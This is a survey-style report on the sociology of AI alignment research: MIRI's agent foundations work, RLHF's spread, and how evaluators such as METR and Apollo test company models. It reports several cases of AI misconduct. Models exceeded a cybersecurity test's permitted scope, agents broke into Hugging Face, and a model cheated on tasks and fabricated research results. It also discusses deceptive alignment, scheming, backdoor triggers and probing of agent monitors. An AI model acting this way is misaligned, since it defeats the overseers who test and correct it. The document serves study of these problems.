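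This explanation is still a hypothesis, because no published study seems to have sorted the papers that cite Christiano and colleagues, InstructGPT or DPO by field or purpose. Researchers could find the citing papers through OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, another large index of academic papers. They would need to read a random sample from each year, because they could not tell from the venue alone whether a paper has a safety aim.

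Gehrmann studied what papers on reward models cite. He took up to 300 papers a year from 2021 to 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts of the works they cited. Almost 40% of the citations went to works containing "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy", which he treated as signs that a work belonged to the same field. Fewer than 10% of citations were between work on reward models and work on evaluation metrics, the automatic measures that language researchers use to score text. Reward-model papers mainly cited work from machine-learning venues, not language or vision conferences.

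These percentages are rough because "policy" appears in many reinforcement learning papers that have nothing to do with human feedback, and Gehrmann warns that the exact numbers depend on the keywords. They also don't distinguish safety research from other work. Still, the pattern fits a speciality within machine learning that has its own literature, and Gehrmann gives an example of what that speciality may be overlooking. He tested a small translation metric from 2022 on the harder questions in a reward-model benchmark. It picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, but did much worse on translations into English.

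Reward-model papers also cite very recent work. In those from 2025, 62% of citations went to papers less than two years old, compared with 47% in papers on evaluation metrics. Founding papers may therefore disappear from reference lists while their methods remain in use, which sociologists of science call "obliteration by incorporation". Some older safety papers are still cited. Gehrmann, who works at Bloomberg, cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* when he discusses reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, even though his own aim is to improve how people measure text quality.

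Two papers from 2026 show how far the method has spread. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reviews it from a statistical perspective and cites new work in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* and *Operations Research*. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* replaces the human evaluators with citation counts. Its researchers paired papers from the same field and year, trained a model to predict which had more citations, and used that model to reward another for proposing research ideas with high potential impact. They call the last step "preference alignment", so a keyword search for "alignment" could count the paper as alignment research.

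Human preferences are also no longer the only common source of rewards. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* explains that developers train models on tasks with a checkable result, such as a mathematical answer or a program that must pass tests, and use preferences where there is no right answer, such as deciding which of two poems is better. A search for "human feedback" will therefore miss many researchers who use the same reinforcement-learning tools, and a search for "reward model" will miss those who have switched to DPO.

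## Agent foundations as a separate group

Agent foundations stayed so small that one nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shaped much of its history, whereas so many people adopted RLHF methods that RLHF became hard to identify as a community. MIRI employed the people who wrote the best-known agent foundations papers, decided in 2018 to keep most of its new research private, and parted with its agent foundations team in 2024.

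### MIRI's papers and their readers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that this assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. By its own account, MIRI concentrated on agent foundations from 2013.

Five MIRI researchers wrote the group's best-known technical paper, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016), about uncertainty in mathematics. Standard probability theory requires anyone who is certain of basic arithmetic to be equally certain of everything that follows from it. It therefore gives no guidance on how confident someone should be that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 before they work it out. The paper treats probabilities as prices on a stock market, where a share in a mathematical statement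 pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The prices must not let any trader with a reasonably fast strategy make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, and the paper describes an algorithm that meets this condition. If distant digits of π are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to give each one about a 10% chance of being a 7.

The paper has more than 120 pages, about 50 of them appendices of proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", partly because it uses computing resources inefficiently.

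*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. In one example, an agent can take either $5 or $10. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, takes the $5 if it can prove that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it always takes the $5. Taking the $5 makes the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" true, because in formal logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. Löb's theorem, a result about what a system can prove about its own proofs, lets the agent turn this circular reasoning into a valid proof.

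Machine-learning researchers usually want to know whether a method improves a model, and neither paper offers a method that does. In MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), Nate Soares, who led the institute, wrote that machine-learning researchers did not use logical induction and were not meant to. He valued it for "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He wrote that a few years earlier MIRI could not have written down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts.

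### The decision to keep research private

In the same post, Soares announced that most new results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them. One reason was that a better understanding of how to align AI might also help people build it. Soares gave interval arithmetic as an example of an insight that wouldn't. It calculates upper and lower limits for an answer, which guards against rounding errors but does not speed up computers. Soares thought MIRI should share insights of that kind widely. His other example was probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to how people developed machine learning. He thought it very difficult to predict which kind MIRI would find.

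He also said that researchers thought more freely in closed sessions, and that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time. He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, making it harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money, get feedback, and work with outsiders who cared about the same problems.

The technical details that Soares specifically declined to share came from a newer programme, which ran alongside agent foundations. Its researchers wrote software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, and looked for an alternative to the way people train neural networks. In December 2020 he wrote that this programme had "largely failed". MIRI then changed direction again:

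| Period | MIRI's main focus |
|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | Agent foundations, and helping the wider alignment field get started |
| 2017–2020 | The newer, engineering-heavy programme |
| 2021–2022 | Looking for better plans, with some support for earlier research |
| From 2023 | Policy and communications, with research as a lower priority |

In MIRI's strategy update, one contributor dissented, arguing that research was still the institute's greater strength in the longer term. But in June 2024 MIRI announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about whether such work could produce significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) that he had been out of a job for over a month and had not yet secured funding.

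### Subject, outlet or secrecy

The group's output depends on very few people. Demski and Garrabrant alone wrote up to 19% of the foundations articles in the map by Kirchner and colleagues. Silva and Oduro found little of the group's work at major conferences, and even Anna Salamon, a supporter on MIRI's board, described the institute in 2018 as "sitting reclusively off by itself".

There is much less evidence from citations. No published study seems to have counted who cites *Logical Induction* or *Embedded Agency*, or how many of those citations come from other alignment groups. The agent foundations group may be isolated because of its subject, where its members publish, or MIRI's secrecy about its results.

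Agent foundations is probably distant from machine learning mainly because of its subject. *Logical Induction* draws heavily on earlier scholarship, but much of it is by philosophers, logicians and statisticians such as I. J. Good, who wrote about the problem in 1950. The paper belongs to an old academic tradition that most people who train neural networks have no reason to read. It also cites a 2014 paper by Paul Christiano, who later helped develop RLHF, so one of the people best placed to connect the two groups had worked on the same problem.

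The choice of outlet also matters, though it depends partly on the subject. Soares complained that no AI venue would accept a paper whose main result was that its authors were now slightly less confused. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a short version of the logical induction paper, appeared at a conference on rationality and knowledge rather than at one of the large machine-learning conferences.

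Some of the separation comes from mutual dislike. In 2025 the organisers of Iliad, which runs conferences on the mathematics of alignment, wrote that academics complained that alignment research was sloppy and reinvented existing ideas, while alignment researchers complained that academia was slow and unwilling to face the hard problems. The organisers thought there was substantial truth in many of these criticisms.

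Secrecy probably explains the least about agent foundations itself. The preprint of *Embedded Agency* and another major MIRI-supported paper both appeared in 2019, after the new policy began. But the effect of secrecy is also the hardest of the three to measure, because a map of the field after 2018 can't include work that nobody outside MIRI could cite.

Adding forum posts to a citation network built from conference data would help distinguish between the first two explanations. If the outlet is the main barrier, the posts should add many links between theorists and the other groups. If the subject is the main barrier, most of the new links should be between theorists.

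### Inner alignment and deceptive alignment

The strongest evidence against isolation is the other 2019 paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues pointed out that training searches for a network that scores well on one objective, but the resulting network may pursue a different one. They imagined an agent trained to reach the doors in a maze. If every door in training is red, the agent may have learned to seek red things, and would then walk past a blue door to reach a red object that isn't a door.

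"Risks from Learned Optimization" called the problem of matching the network's goal to the training objective "inner alignment", and the problem of matching the training objective to what the programmers want "outer alignment". In the worst case, which it called "deceptive alignment", a network understands the training objective and behaves accordingly, but only as a way of achieving a different goal.

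*Risks from Learned Optimization* grew out of agent foundations. Garrabrant is one of its five authors, and *Embedded Agency* had already warned that a search over many possible programs might find one with its own goals and a reason to hide them. In 2018 MIRI mentioned the forthcoming paper alongside its agent foundations work. But Hubinger and colleagues also took an idea from a paper on learning rewards led by Jan Leike, who had helped develop RLHF. They thanked Leike and Christiano for feedback.

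"Risks from Learned Optimization" bears on the work of all three other groups: interpretability, evaluations and RLHF. It defines an optimiser by its internal structure, so researchers would need interpretability, not just observations of behaviour, to tell whether a system is one. A deceptive model might pass evaluators' tests. In RLHF, a perfect reward model would solve only the outer problem, because the trained model could still learn a different goal. Casper and colleagues later listed almost exactly this problem among RLHF's fundamental limits.

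These ideas have also entered experimental research. The Alignment Journal lists deceptive alignment among the research topics of Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, along with evaluations of dangerous capabilities and of models' tendency to scheme.

The success of this paper may not show up as a success for agent foundations. Evan Hubinger was among the most prolific authors in Kirchner and colleagues' "tool alignment" cluster, not in their foundations cluster. If a study groups researchers by what they mostly write about, anyone whose theoretical ideas lead them into empirical work will seem to have always belonged to another group.

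### Agents in mainstream AI research

Other researchers have used the mathematics directly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) cites *Embedded Agency* and develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. Most of its 13 authors work at Google. The theory extends AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI, so those environments can't include another agent like it.

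Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to let equally powerful agents predict each other. Benya Fallenstein and others developed these oracles with MIRI's involvement and described them in 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, and gives random answers where a definite one would cause a contradiction. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Under classical game theory, even two identical copies of an agent should betray each other. The agents in the new theory can cooperate, because each treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do.

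The researchers call the 2015 construction a "landmark", clear evidence that MIRI's mathematics mattered to people at a large AI company. They wanted to improve how several agents learn together, and did not present the paper mainly as alignment research. But Hutter is one of them, so the connection is partly due to people who had worked on AIXI for years. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), part of the same line of research, examines what happens if AIXI explains its own actions by the same rules as everything else. People had usually assumed, but not proved, that this change would fail.

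Causal-incentives research also connects the theory of agents with an AI company. Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind and others draw diagrams with arrows from causes to effects to work out what an agent has reason to influence. For example, a recommendation system rewarded for clicks has an incentive to change users' tastes if its choices can do so and the change would lead to more clicks. *Discovering Agents*, which Delaney and colleagues count as a company paper, uses causal models to define an agent as something that would act differently if its actions had different effects.

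Singular learning theory is closer to interpretability. Sumio Watanabe developed it as a theory of statistical learning. Many different settings of a network's weights can produce the same behaviour, and the theory uses the geometry of those settings to measure how complex the learned solution is. Researchers at the nonprofit Timaeus hope that changes in this measure during training will reveal when new structures form inside the network. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel compares Timaeus with Simplex, which bases its alignment research on another mathematical framework, James Crutchfield's computational mechanics. He also connects these communities personally, having posted announcements for Timaeus, the ILIAD conferences and a conference on agent foundations.

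These last two examples are weaker evidence about agent foundations than they may seem. The first ILIAD conference, in 2024, had separate tracks for agent foundations, causal incentives and singular learning theory. A study that counts all three as "agent foundations" will find a well-connected group, while one that uses the narrower sense will find several neighbouring groups, some better connected than agent foundations.

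### The researchers and their funding

By 2026 no single employer had taken MIRI's place. Iliad, a nonprofit that describes itself as an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, had become the main meeting point. About 120 people attended its 2024 conference in Berkeley, where speakers included Garrabrant, Everitt, John Wentworth and Jesse Hoogland, who led the track on singular learning theory. Iliad planned for 150 to 200 people at its third conference, in August 2026, whose topics included scalable oversight and using debate for safety, both close to RLHF. Its conference on agent foundations, at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, had about 35 places.

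People at the same conference don't necessarily influence one another. The ILIAD organisers told participants that they might be interested in every track, in one or two, or in none. The first issue of the conference's proceedings contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months to appear. Asked about the proceedings' scope, an organiser said they generally wanted to avoid subjects that already had good journals, which ruled out almost all interpretability. The proceedings may help theorists reach academia, but interpretability researchers have little reason to publish in them.

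Iliad also trains newcomers, whom it chooses by what it calls "estimated mathematical strength". Its three-month fellowship in London is open to people with a doctorate or postdoctoral position in mathematics, physics or a related field. Selecting for mathematics will probably keep agent foundations distinct from machine learning. But Iliad also runs three- or four-week courses that cover technical alignment broadly, so its newcomers should learn more about the other groups than someone who only read MIRI's papers.

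Philanthropy pays for much of this research. Fellows receive $6,000 a month for travel and housing, and *Fall 2026 Iliad Intensives & Fellowship* promises to help them get another 6 to 24 months of donor funding. The Alignment Journal, which Iliad is helping to set up, will also rely on philanthropy. It will start with foundational research, and its advisers include Hutter, Krakovna and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Companies pay for some of the work too, since Google employs most of the team behind the 2025 theory of embedded agents.

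Other groups have formed to work on related problems. Matt Dellago's LessWrong page has announcements for AIXI Labs, which studies Hutter's model as a safety problem, and Principia, where Andrew Saxe leads theoretical research on how networks learn. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, aims to define safety precisely and design systems with guarantees that people can analyse in advance. Its founders come from cryptography and other fields, so they may pursue some of MIRI's aims without its concepts.

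Government money is also available for related mathematics. AISI runs the Alignment Project, a funding programme with partners in government, industry and philanthropy, and one of its advisers favours research into provable guarantees of alignment. Such guarantees could come from many areas of mathematics and computer science, so the adviser's interest may not lead to support for agent foundations.

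### Whether the ideas spread without citations

Soares did not expect other researchers to use MIRI's work immediately. He compared it to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned their ideas into a few equations. On this view, a lack of citations in 2018 was not a sign of failure, and once the ideas became useful, people might credit whoever had explained them best.

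Inner alignment fits this account fairly well, since an engineer who has never read Hubinger and colleagues can still worry that a model has learned the wrong goal. But the concept had more than one source. Hubinger and colleagues described it as a kind of "reward-result gap", a term from Leike's paper. Work on embedded agents also came from outside MIRI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports that Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had studied such agents extensively in papers from 2011 and 2012. A later paper on embedded agents that cites nobody at MIRI may therefore not have drawn on MIRI's work.

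The opposing view is that most of the work had little effect. Both views are consistent with an absence of citations, so that absence can't show which is right. However, people who borrow a theorem usually cite it, as Meulemans and colleagues did, while people who borrow a phrase often don't. Agent foundations has therefore probably influenced how other researchers describe the dangers of AI more than a citation count would show. Its mathematics is much less likely to have had uncounted influence, and there is little sign so far that other alignment groups use logical induction.

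MIRI's change of strategy is weak evidence for either view because its leaders doubted that the research would produce results in time, which is different from finding it wrong. Searching the full text of alignment papers would be more informative. Researchers could count how many papers use "inner alignment" or "deceptive alignment" without citing the 2019 paper, then ask a sample of their authors where they first encountered the idea.

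## Evaluations research across laboratories, institutes and universities

Unlike agent foundations researchers, who can work with pen and paper, evaluators need a model to test. Companies control access to the most capable models, so outside evaluators deal with these companies constantly. Much of this contact never leads to a joint paper, so it doesn't appear in co-authorship networks.

### How evaluations became a speciality

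The oldest source of evaluations research is benchmarking, in which researchers give many systems the same test and compare their scores. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) traces benchmarking to the 1980s. By the early 2020s, researchers were testing language models for bias, toxicity and truthfulness as well as accuracy.

Evaluations research took red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, from security testing. Benchmark scores are usually averages, while red-teamers look for the worst case. A model that refuses 999 of 1,000 requests for help with a weapon might score 99.9% on a benchmark, but a red-teamer would report the one request it answered. Burden and colleagues say that "evals", their name for this kind of safety testing, developed largely in response to the risks of language models. They give a 2022 red-teaming study by Deep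 Ganguli and others as a typical example.

Safety researchers were also concerned about dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or spreading to other computers. They wanted to know whether a model could do these things at all, even if no ordinary user would ask it to.

Evaluations became a named speciality in 2023. In February, Steven Adler, Anne le Roux and Jade Leung organised a one-day workshop on dangerous capabilities evaluations. In March, ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, reported its tests of GPT-4 and Claude. In December, the team became a separate nonprofit called METR, whose *Updates* describe 2023 as the team's first full year.

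### Two defining papers

In December 2022, a team led by Ethan Perez at Anthropic published a way to have language models write test questions, which are slow to write by hand. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the team tested models on more than 150 evaluations generated this way and found previously unreported behaviours. Burden and colleagues place this paper between benchmarking and evals, because it used standardised questions to look for unsafe behaviour.

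Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that a model may say, when asked, that it does not object to being shut down, but that this is little evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown.

Their own paper mainly supplied a framework. They distinguished tests of whether a model could cause extreme harm from tests of whether it would be inclined to. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, from cyberattacks to self-proliferation, and described how test results should affect decisions about training and releasing a model. As a rule of thumb, they recommended treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned.

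Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one, Jack Clark, at Anthropic. Paul Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center, and the other seven came from universities and policy institutes. The paper adds 210 links to a simple co-authorship network, 32 of them between employees of different AI companies.

Contact with the other alignment groups is easier to see in the acknowledgments. Shevlane and colleagues thank Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, and Evan Hubinger, Tom Everitt and Victoria Krakovna, who have all worked on theories of agents or misalignment.

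### Testing other people's models

METR studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve were produced in partnership with developers, and three had no company involvement.

All three independent reports, from 2025, covered open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, which develops Qwen. Anyone could download these models, so researchers could study them without asking the developer. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, worried that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

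METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, but its partnership reports have concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic. Of the 12 reports, nine covered OpenAI models and five covered Anthropic models, including two that covered both. None covered a model from the other three companies.

Apollo Research, another independent organisation, specialises in testing for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government but works with the companies. In August 2026 it told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had gone beyond the permitted scope of a cybersecurity test. Two of the 19 events involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also funds METR, another evaluator, and partners with it.

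Outside evaluators often need more than the public version of a model. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also answered questions about its practices and described incidents inside the company. METR could not have obtained most of this without OpenAI's cooperation.

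Access to unreleased models comes with secrecy. METR (2026) explains that it gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers testing a model see its output. Staff also avoid confirming which models they cannot access, because outsiders could work out the rest by elimination. A team's colleagues at METR may therefore not know which company it is working with, and someone building a collaboration network from published papers will not know either.

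### Collaboration recorded in reports and system cards

In 2023, OpenAI described ARC Evals' tests of GPT-4 in the model's system card. In one test, ARC Evals used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for small jobs. The system card therefore covers work by two organisations, but a bibliographic database would probably credit only OpenAI, if it included the document at all.

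In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic separately published the results of a joint evaluation in which each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Both companies had first relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) thanked the Anthropic researchers who collaborated but did not name them, and its report listed only "OpenAI" as author.

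OpenAI worked with Apollo Research to design its scheming tests, which comprised 13 situations in which a model's goals conflicted. In one, the model could get a restricted tool only by promising not to use it, although using it would produce a much better result. The researchers ran each situation 100 times per model and recorded how often the model schemed. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall.

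OpenAI warned against treating these results as a fair comparison. Its researchers had developed almost all the test situations by looking for failures in OpenAI's own smaller models, so the tests might have missed different weaknesses in another company's models. The exercise was more useful as an exchange of methods. Anthropic's tests covered subjects that OpenAI's did not, such as whistleblowing, and OpenAI concluded that shared testing software would make future exchanges easier.

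Co-authorship gives a nearly backwards picture of how closely OpenAI and Anthropic worked together on evaluations. The 2023 paper on extreme risks creates two co-authorship links between their employees, and the joint evaluation creates none. But the joint evaluation required each company to test the other's models and share the results, while the paper mainly required its authors to agree on an argument.

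METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol likewise appeared as METR's own report. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. The result depended on how METR treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
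| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded, partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far beyond others. OpenAI's system card also acknowledged that the model sometimes cheated and fabricated research results, as the trade publication R&D World reported. Reconstructing this collaboration requires documents from both METR and OpenAI.

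After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrusted AI, spent six days working at OpenAI, according to METR's summary, reposted by beSpacific as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents.

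A better map of evaluations research would record who tested whose models, with an arrow from the tester to the developer. System cards and evaluators' reports contain enough information to start such a map. The map would still miss undisclosed tests, and it would need to distinguish a week of public access from several weeks inside a company.

### Whether dependent evaluators are independent

Evaluators who rely on a company for access are arguably not independent of it. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

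METR replies that OpenAI had informally agreed to check only for confidential information, and that METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of this check. METR could also freely publish any part of the evaluation based on information that had since become public. Lucas Sato of METR gave a similar answer about an earlier OpenAI model and listed what the company had removed, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. METR accepts no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free computing from them. It thinks trying out methods of outside testing is worthwhile even before formal oversight exists, but says the public should not mistake its evaluation for such oversight.

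The best evidence for METR's reply is a review it published in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating scientific research was very low, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. On the most important question, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the lowest answer was "<50% chance". Five people initially chose other answers, and Anthropic followed up with them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objected that this range was far too wide and that employees might feel pressure to give reassuring answers in the follow-up.

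METR found that Anthropic had counted one person who never directly answered the question as agreeing that the model fell short. METR accepted that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report, so it wrote a second version of the review that assumed the changes. An outside group seems to have influenced a company's account of risk without either side needing to cite the other in a paper.

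This shows that METR can publish serious criticism of a company that gives it access. But a company can still influence evaluators, even without editing their reports, by inviting someone else next time. METR hopes to limit companies to redacting sensitive information, with no general veto. A legal right to test models would change the relationship more. According to Axios, Anthropic supported a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports on the findings. OpenAI endorsed a less strict version.

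### A connection between the groups or a new group

No published study seems to have counted citations or co-authorships between evaluations and the other three alignment groups. The closest is a study by Burden and colleagues, who labelled more than 125 papers on AI evaluation by their goals, methods and research culture, and sorted them into six "paradigms". They placed 72 papers in benchmarking and 13 in evals. The six counts add up to 132, while the reported percentages imply a total of about 126 papers, so at most six papers belonged to more than one paradigm.

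They describe these paradigms as insular and say that researchers overlook one another's contributions. But they did not measure citations, and they sought out papers that differed from one another, which makes overlap look rarer. They also excluded mechanistic interpretability, so their map can't show whether evaluators use it.

The references in a few documents can illustrate the possibilities, though three documents are far too few to establish a pattern:

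| Document | Interpretability | RLHF | Theories of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues (2023) | Cites work by Olah and Nanda as a tool that evaluators will need | Cites a dialogue agent trained with human feedback | Cites Orseau and Armstrong on AI systems that resist shutdown |
| Burden and colleagues (2025) | Recommends a survey to readers, but excludes the subject | Cites Christiano and colleagues on correcting flaws that tests reveal | Cites a theoretical paper as an example of work outside the survey |
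| METR's review of Anthropic's report (2026) | No role in the argument | No role in the argument | No role in the argument |

Shevlane and colleagues drew on all three groups to set out an agenda. METR's reviewers had a narrower task and relied mostly on METR's own studies and Anthropic's documents. If routine evaluation reports resemble the review more than the agenda, evaluations will look increasingly separate as more reports are published. Even the agenda does not credit every source directly. Its explanation of deceptive alignment cites a 2022 paper by Richard Ngo and others, not the 2019 paper that introduced the term.

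Evaluators also provide problems for other groups to work on. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers trained models to behave dangerously when they encountered a particular trigger, then showed that probes, a simple interpretability method, could detect when the models were about to do so. In 2026 they released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, so researchers could compare ways of finding those behaviours. Anthropic publishes some of this work on a blog meant partly for findings it does not think warrant a full publication, so citation databases may miss these connections too.

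Evaluations research is probably becoming its own speciality. It has dedicated employers, and METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR also says on its *Careers* page that it contributed to two standards for evaluation methods, STREAM and AEF-1. So far, there is much stronger evidence that evaluators connect companies, nonprofits and governments than that they connect interpretability, RLHF and agent foundations.

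## Where each group publishes

Evaluators publish much of their work in system cards and reports, and the other three groups also have outlets outside journals and conferences. The table covers six kinds of outlet. "Measured" entries are based on a count of papers, posts or submissions, and "reported" entries on what researchers or organisers have said. A dash means there seems to be neither a count nor such a statement.

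| Outlet | Interpretability | RLHF | Agent foundations | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forums | Main outlet for mechanistic work until mid-2023 (reported) | Arguments about its merits (reported) | Most articles up to early 2022 (measured) | – |
| Company sites and papers, 2022 to July 2024 | 19 papers (measured) | 31 papers (measured) | – | 9 papers (measured), plus system cards (reported) |
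| arXiv | Rare for mechanistic work until mid-2023 (reported) | Most applied alignment work up to early 2022, including some RLHF (measured) | A minority of articles up to early 2022 (measured) | – |
| ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | 657 papers (measured) | 621 papers (measured) | 27 papers (measured) | 89 papers (measured) |
| NLP conferences, 2018–2023 | 477 papers at ACL and EMNLP (measured) | – | – | – |
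| Specialist meetings | 99 submissions to BlackboxNLP in 2025 (measured) | Topic of a 2026 conference track on alignment (reported) | Nine papers in ILIAD's first proceedings (measured) | Topic of the same 2026 track (reported) |

The numbers can be roughly compared within a row but not between rows, because the rows come from studies that used different definitions. The categories only approximate the four groups, but agent foundations still stands out, with 27 papers at the three machine-learning conferences in eight years. The only forum counts are old, ending before evaluations became a named speciality.

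### The Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum replaced a site that covered only agent foundations and had hosted technical discussion since about 2015. The LessWrong team found the old site hard to maintain and thought it put off newcomers, and in July 2018 they opened a test version of the new one. Their post *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* called agent foundations "one particular paradigm" and said that changes in AI had made a wider scope worthwhile. The full site opened on 29 October. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) wrote that a core goal was to help new people start technical research.

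Only 50 to 100 members could post directly on the AI Alignment Forum. Everyone else wrote on LessWrong, and members could promote posts they liked to the forum. Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit posts for approval, which can take a few days. Working on alignment professionally is not enough for membership. According to the forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, people are likely to be offered membership only after several existing members are excited about their work.

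In a survey of 34 people invited to the forum's test version, respondents wanted to see machine-learning research from company safety teams almost as often as theoretical research (4.2 and 4.4 out of 5, respectively). The forum's later tilt towards theory was therefore probably due more to applied researchers having other places to publish than to what early users wanted.

The FAQ also recommended four introductions to the field, including *Embedded Agency* and Paul Christiano's series on training AI systems with help from other AI systems. A newcomer who followed the list would find agent foundations and ideas close to RLHF on the same site. One reader who followed it in late 2021 found *Embedded Agency* a confusing place to start. A later commenter pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability.

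### Distill and research websites

Interpretability researchers had a more polished outlet in Distill, an online journal of interactive machine-learning articles that published OpenAI's Circuits thread. Distill went on indefinite hiatus in 2021. The researchers who had moved to Anthropic continued with the Transformer Circuits thread, a series on their own website.

Researchers classify Distill articles differently. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the Circuits thread as blog posts, while Kirchner and colleagues filed 49 Distill articles under "reports". A study limited to journal and conference papers could include or exclude the founding documents of mechanistic interpretability, depending on how they are classified.

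Websites were also an important outlet for agent foundations research. MIRI's site supplied 479 of the 1,326 blog and website articles that Kirchner and colleagues collected, more than any other site. Their map of the field left out all of these articles.

### Workshops and SaTML

Safety workshops at larger conferences offer peer review, but not all of them publish proceedings. The AISafety 2024 workshop assigned two or three reviewers to each paper and published archival proceedings, according to its call on EasyChair. The Safe AI Workshop (2026) in Amsterdam also reviewed submissions but published no proceedings, so that authors could submit the same work elsewhere. A paper they never submitted elsewhere would probably not appear in a citation index.

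Researchers in machine-learning security turned their workshops into a conference, SaTML. In *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Papernot (2022) invited papers for its first meeting, in February 2023. He and his co-chair wanted to study the weaknesses of machine-learning systems and to build "a unified, coherent scientific community". After the second meeting, Papernot said in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024* that a community that began at workshops now had "its own home".

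SaTML covers some topics outside AI safety but not all of those within it. The first two papers in dblp's index of the 2023 proceedings, *SaTML 2023* (2023), are about fairness. IEEE's call for the fourth meeting, in Munich in March 2026, lists attacks, defences, privacy, fairness and interpretability, but not human feedback or theories of agents.

### Whether AI safety has its own conference

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh stated that no peer-reviewed conference dealt exclusively with AI safety, so they had to assemble their safety papers from several sources instead of downloading a conference's proceedings.

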